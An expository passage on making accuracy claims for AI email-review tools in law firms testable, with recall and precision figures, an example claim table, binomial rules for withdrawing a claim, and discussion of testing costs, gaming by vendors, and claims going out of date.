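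### Rewriting a vague claim

A hypothetical vendor sells law firms a tool that picks out the emails relevant to a lawsuit, and advertises it as "highly accurate document review". Nobody can test that claim. Even "90 percent accurate" could describe a useless tool. If one email in ten is relevant, a tool that marks every email as irrelevant will be right 90 percent of the time without finding a single relevant one.

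For this kind of work, Williams describes two better measures. Recall is the share of relevant documents that the tool finds, and precision is the share of the documents it selects that are relevant. The vendor could use both in a claim like this:

| Part of the claim | Revised wording |
|---|---|
| Task | Finds relevant emails in English-language disputes over commercial leases |
| Test cases | 4,000 emails from six closed disputes, 400 of them relevant; two lawyers read them all without seeing the tool's choices |
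| Error rate | Missed 20 of the 400 relevant emails, or 5 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 3 to 8 percent); 220 of the 600 emails it selected were irrelevant |
| Date | Version 3.2, tested in November 2026; this claim expires after six months or when we release a new version |
| Known failures | Missed 12 of the 40 relevant emails whose important content was in a scanned attachment |
| Fallback | Have a lawyer read every email with a scanned attachment, and keep your keyword search available |
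| Person responsible | Jane Smith, head of testing, who investigates error reports and notifies customers of changes |

The known failures may be the most useful part. The tool missed 30 percent of relevant emails with important scans, but only about 2 percent of the others. If a third of a firm's relevant emails had such scans, the tool would miss about 11 percent overall, even though the vendor's figure was accurate for its own test.

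The confidence interval accounts only for chance in which emails were sampled, not for this kind of difference. It also treats the emails as independent, although they came from just six disputes, and a seventh could be harder. The firm should therefore run its own test on closed cases, especially since the vendor may be unable to share its clients' emails.

The fallback makes the claim easier to reject.

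### When to withdraw the claim

The vendor now claims that its tool finds 95 percent of relevant emails. Suppose that once a month, a lawyer reads randomly chosen emails, without seeing the tool's choices, until they have found 20 relevant ones. If the tool missed four or more of those 20, the firm suspends the claim and uses the fallback while someone investigates.

If the tool really misses a share q of relevant emails, and its errors are independent, the chance of exactly k misses in n cases is

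C(n, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. Adding up the chances of four or more misses in 20 gives 1.6 percent if the claim is true, and 59 percent if the tool finds only 80 percent of relevant emails. The table compares this with other possible rules.

| Suspend the claim after | Chance if the tool finds 95% | Chance if it finds 90% | Chance if it finds 80% |
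|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more misses in 20 | 7.5% | 32% | 79% |
| 4 or more misses in 20 | 1.6% | 13% | 59% |
| 5 or more misses in 20 | 0.3% | 4% | 37% |
| 7 or more misses in 50 | 1.2% | 23% | 90% |
| 11 or more misses in 100 | 1.1% | 42% | 99% |

With 20 cases, a firm can catch more bad tools only by suspending more good ones. The best balance depends on what the firm would use instead. If a keyword search does nearly as well, a mistaken suspension does little harm, and the firm might suspend a tool after three misses. If the alternative is reading every email by hand, it might wait for five.

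A larger sample improves both sides of this trade-off because luck matters less. Among 20 relevant emails, a tool that finds 95 percent misses 1 on average and a tool that finds 80 percent misses 4, but either could easily miss 2 or 3. Among 100, the averages are 5 and 20, and the results rarely overlap. A larger sample also takes more reading. If one email in ten is relevant, the firm must read about 200 emails to find 20 relevant ones and about 1,000 to find 100. Even with 100, the firm would usually fail to catch a tool that finds 90 percent.

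Repeating the check each month also helps. If the tool finds 80 percent of relevant emails, there is a 93 percent chance that the firm will suspend the claim within three months. But over a year, there is also about a 17 percent chance that the firm will suspend a true claim at least once. If 19 in 20 such claims were true and the rest came from tools that find 80 percent of relevant emails, about a third of suspensions after a single check would involve a true claim. The firm should therefore investigate a suspended claim before concluding that it is false.

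The firm also needs a rule for understated claims. Suppose a vendor claims that its tool finds 80 percent of relevant emails, and the tool finds all 20. The claim is probably too low, because a tool that finds 80 percent would find all 20 only 1.2 percent of the time, while a tool that finds 95 percent would do so 36 percent of the time.

### Cost, gaming, underuse and the next model

All this takes time. If the two lawyers in the example each spent a minute on each of the 4,000 emails, the vendor's test took them a combined 133 hours. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only delayed the problem by postponing its rules. Compulsory tests may well take more effort than they are worth for a cheap tool whose mistakes are easy to spot and fix.

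For riskier tools, if the vendor's test is left out, users may just end up doing the testing. Williams describes this in New York, where official guidance tells legal aid programs to establish their own error rates. These programs have little expertise and end up running small tests whose results nobody can compare. Williams proposes shared benchmarks and software that lets firms run standard tests on their own documents.

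Williams also describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a law firm had a written policy that lawyers must verify AI output, but one of them filed invented material anyway. The policy didn't specify how much checking the tool and task required. A firm that has the tool's error rates for each task could at least set a sensible amount of checking.

Developers can game a test by choosing easy cases, trying several measures and publishing the best one, or defining errors narrowly. Outside audits make this harder. So does the withdrawal rule, because the vendor doesn't choose the cases. The rule works only if the firm picks emails at random and decides which are relevant before it sees the tool's results. Otherwise, a lawyer who likes the tool may decide that an email it missed wasn't relevant.

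Listing a tool's failures could also lead people to avoid it. The general warnings tested by Li and colleagues and the hedges tested by Kim and colleagues increased underuse, but neither identified which answers were wrong. A specific warning such as "Misses relevant emails with scanned attachments" gives a lawyer something to check and less reason to distrust the tool's other results. Cabrera and colleagues found that targeted warnings improved accuracy on two of three tasks, so this approach is promising, but nobody has tested it with a document like the one above.

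The hardest problem is that the next version may make the claim obsolete. An expiry date prevents customers from relying on an old figure indefinitely, and the vendor can rerun its test on each new version. But a version number alone is not enough to keep a claim up to date. Williams points out that a model's performance can change even when its name stays the same, and that changes in the law can make an unchanged tool's answers wrong.

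The cases an AI handles can also change. In *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) imagine a military analyst whose AI identifies enemy vehicles, until the enemy introduces a camouflage pattern that was absent from the training data. The analyst could not learn from any document written beforehand how accurate the AI will be on those vehicles. Tomsett and colleagues want the AI to show high uncertainty when an image is unlike its training data, so that the analyst can adjust their trust case by case. In the law firm, the equivalent might be a dispute full of slang that the tool has never processed. The monthly check could reveal the problem, but only after the tool had missed some emails.
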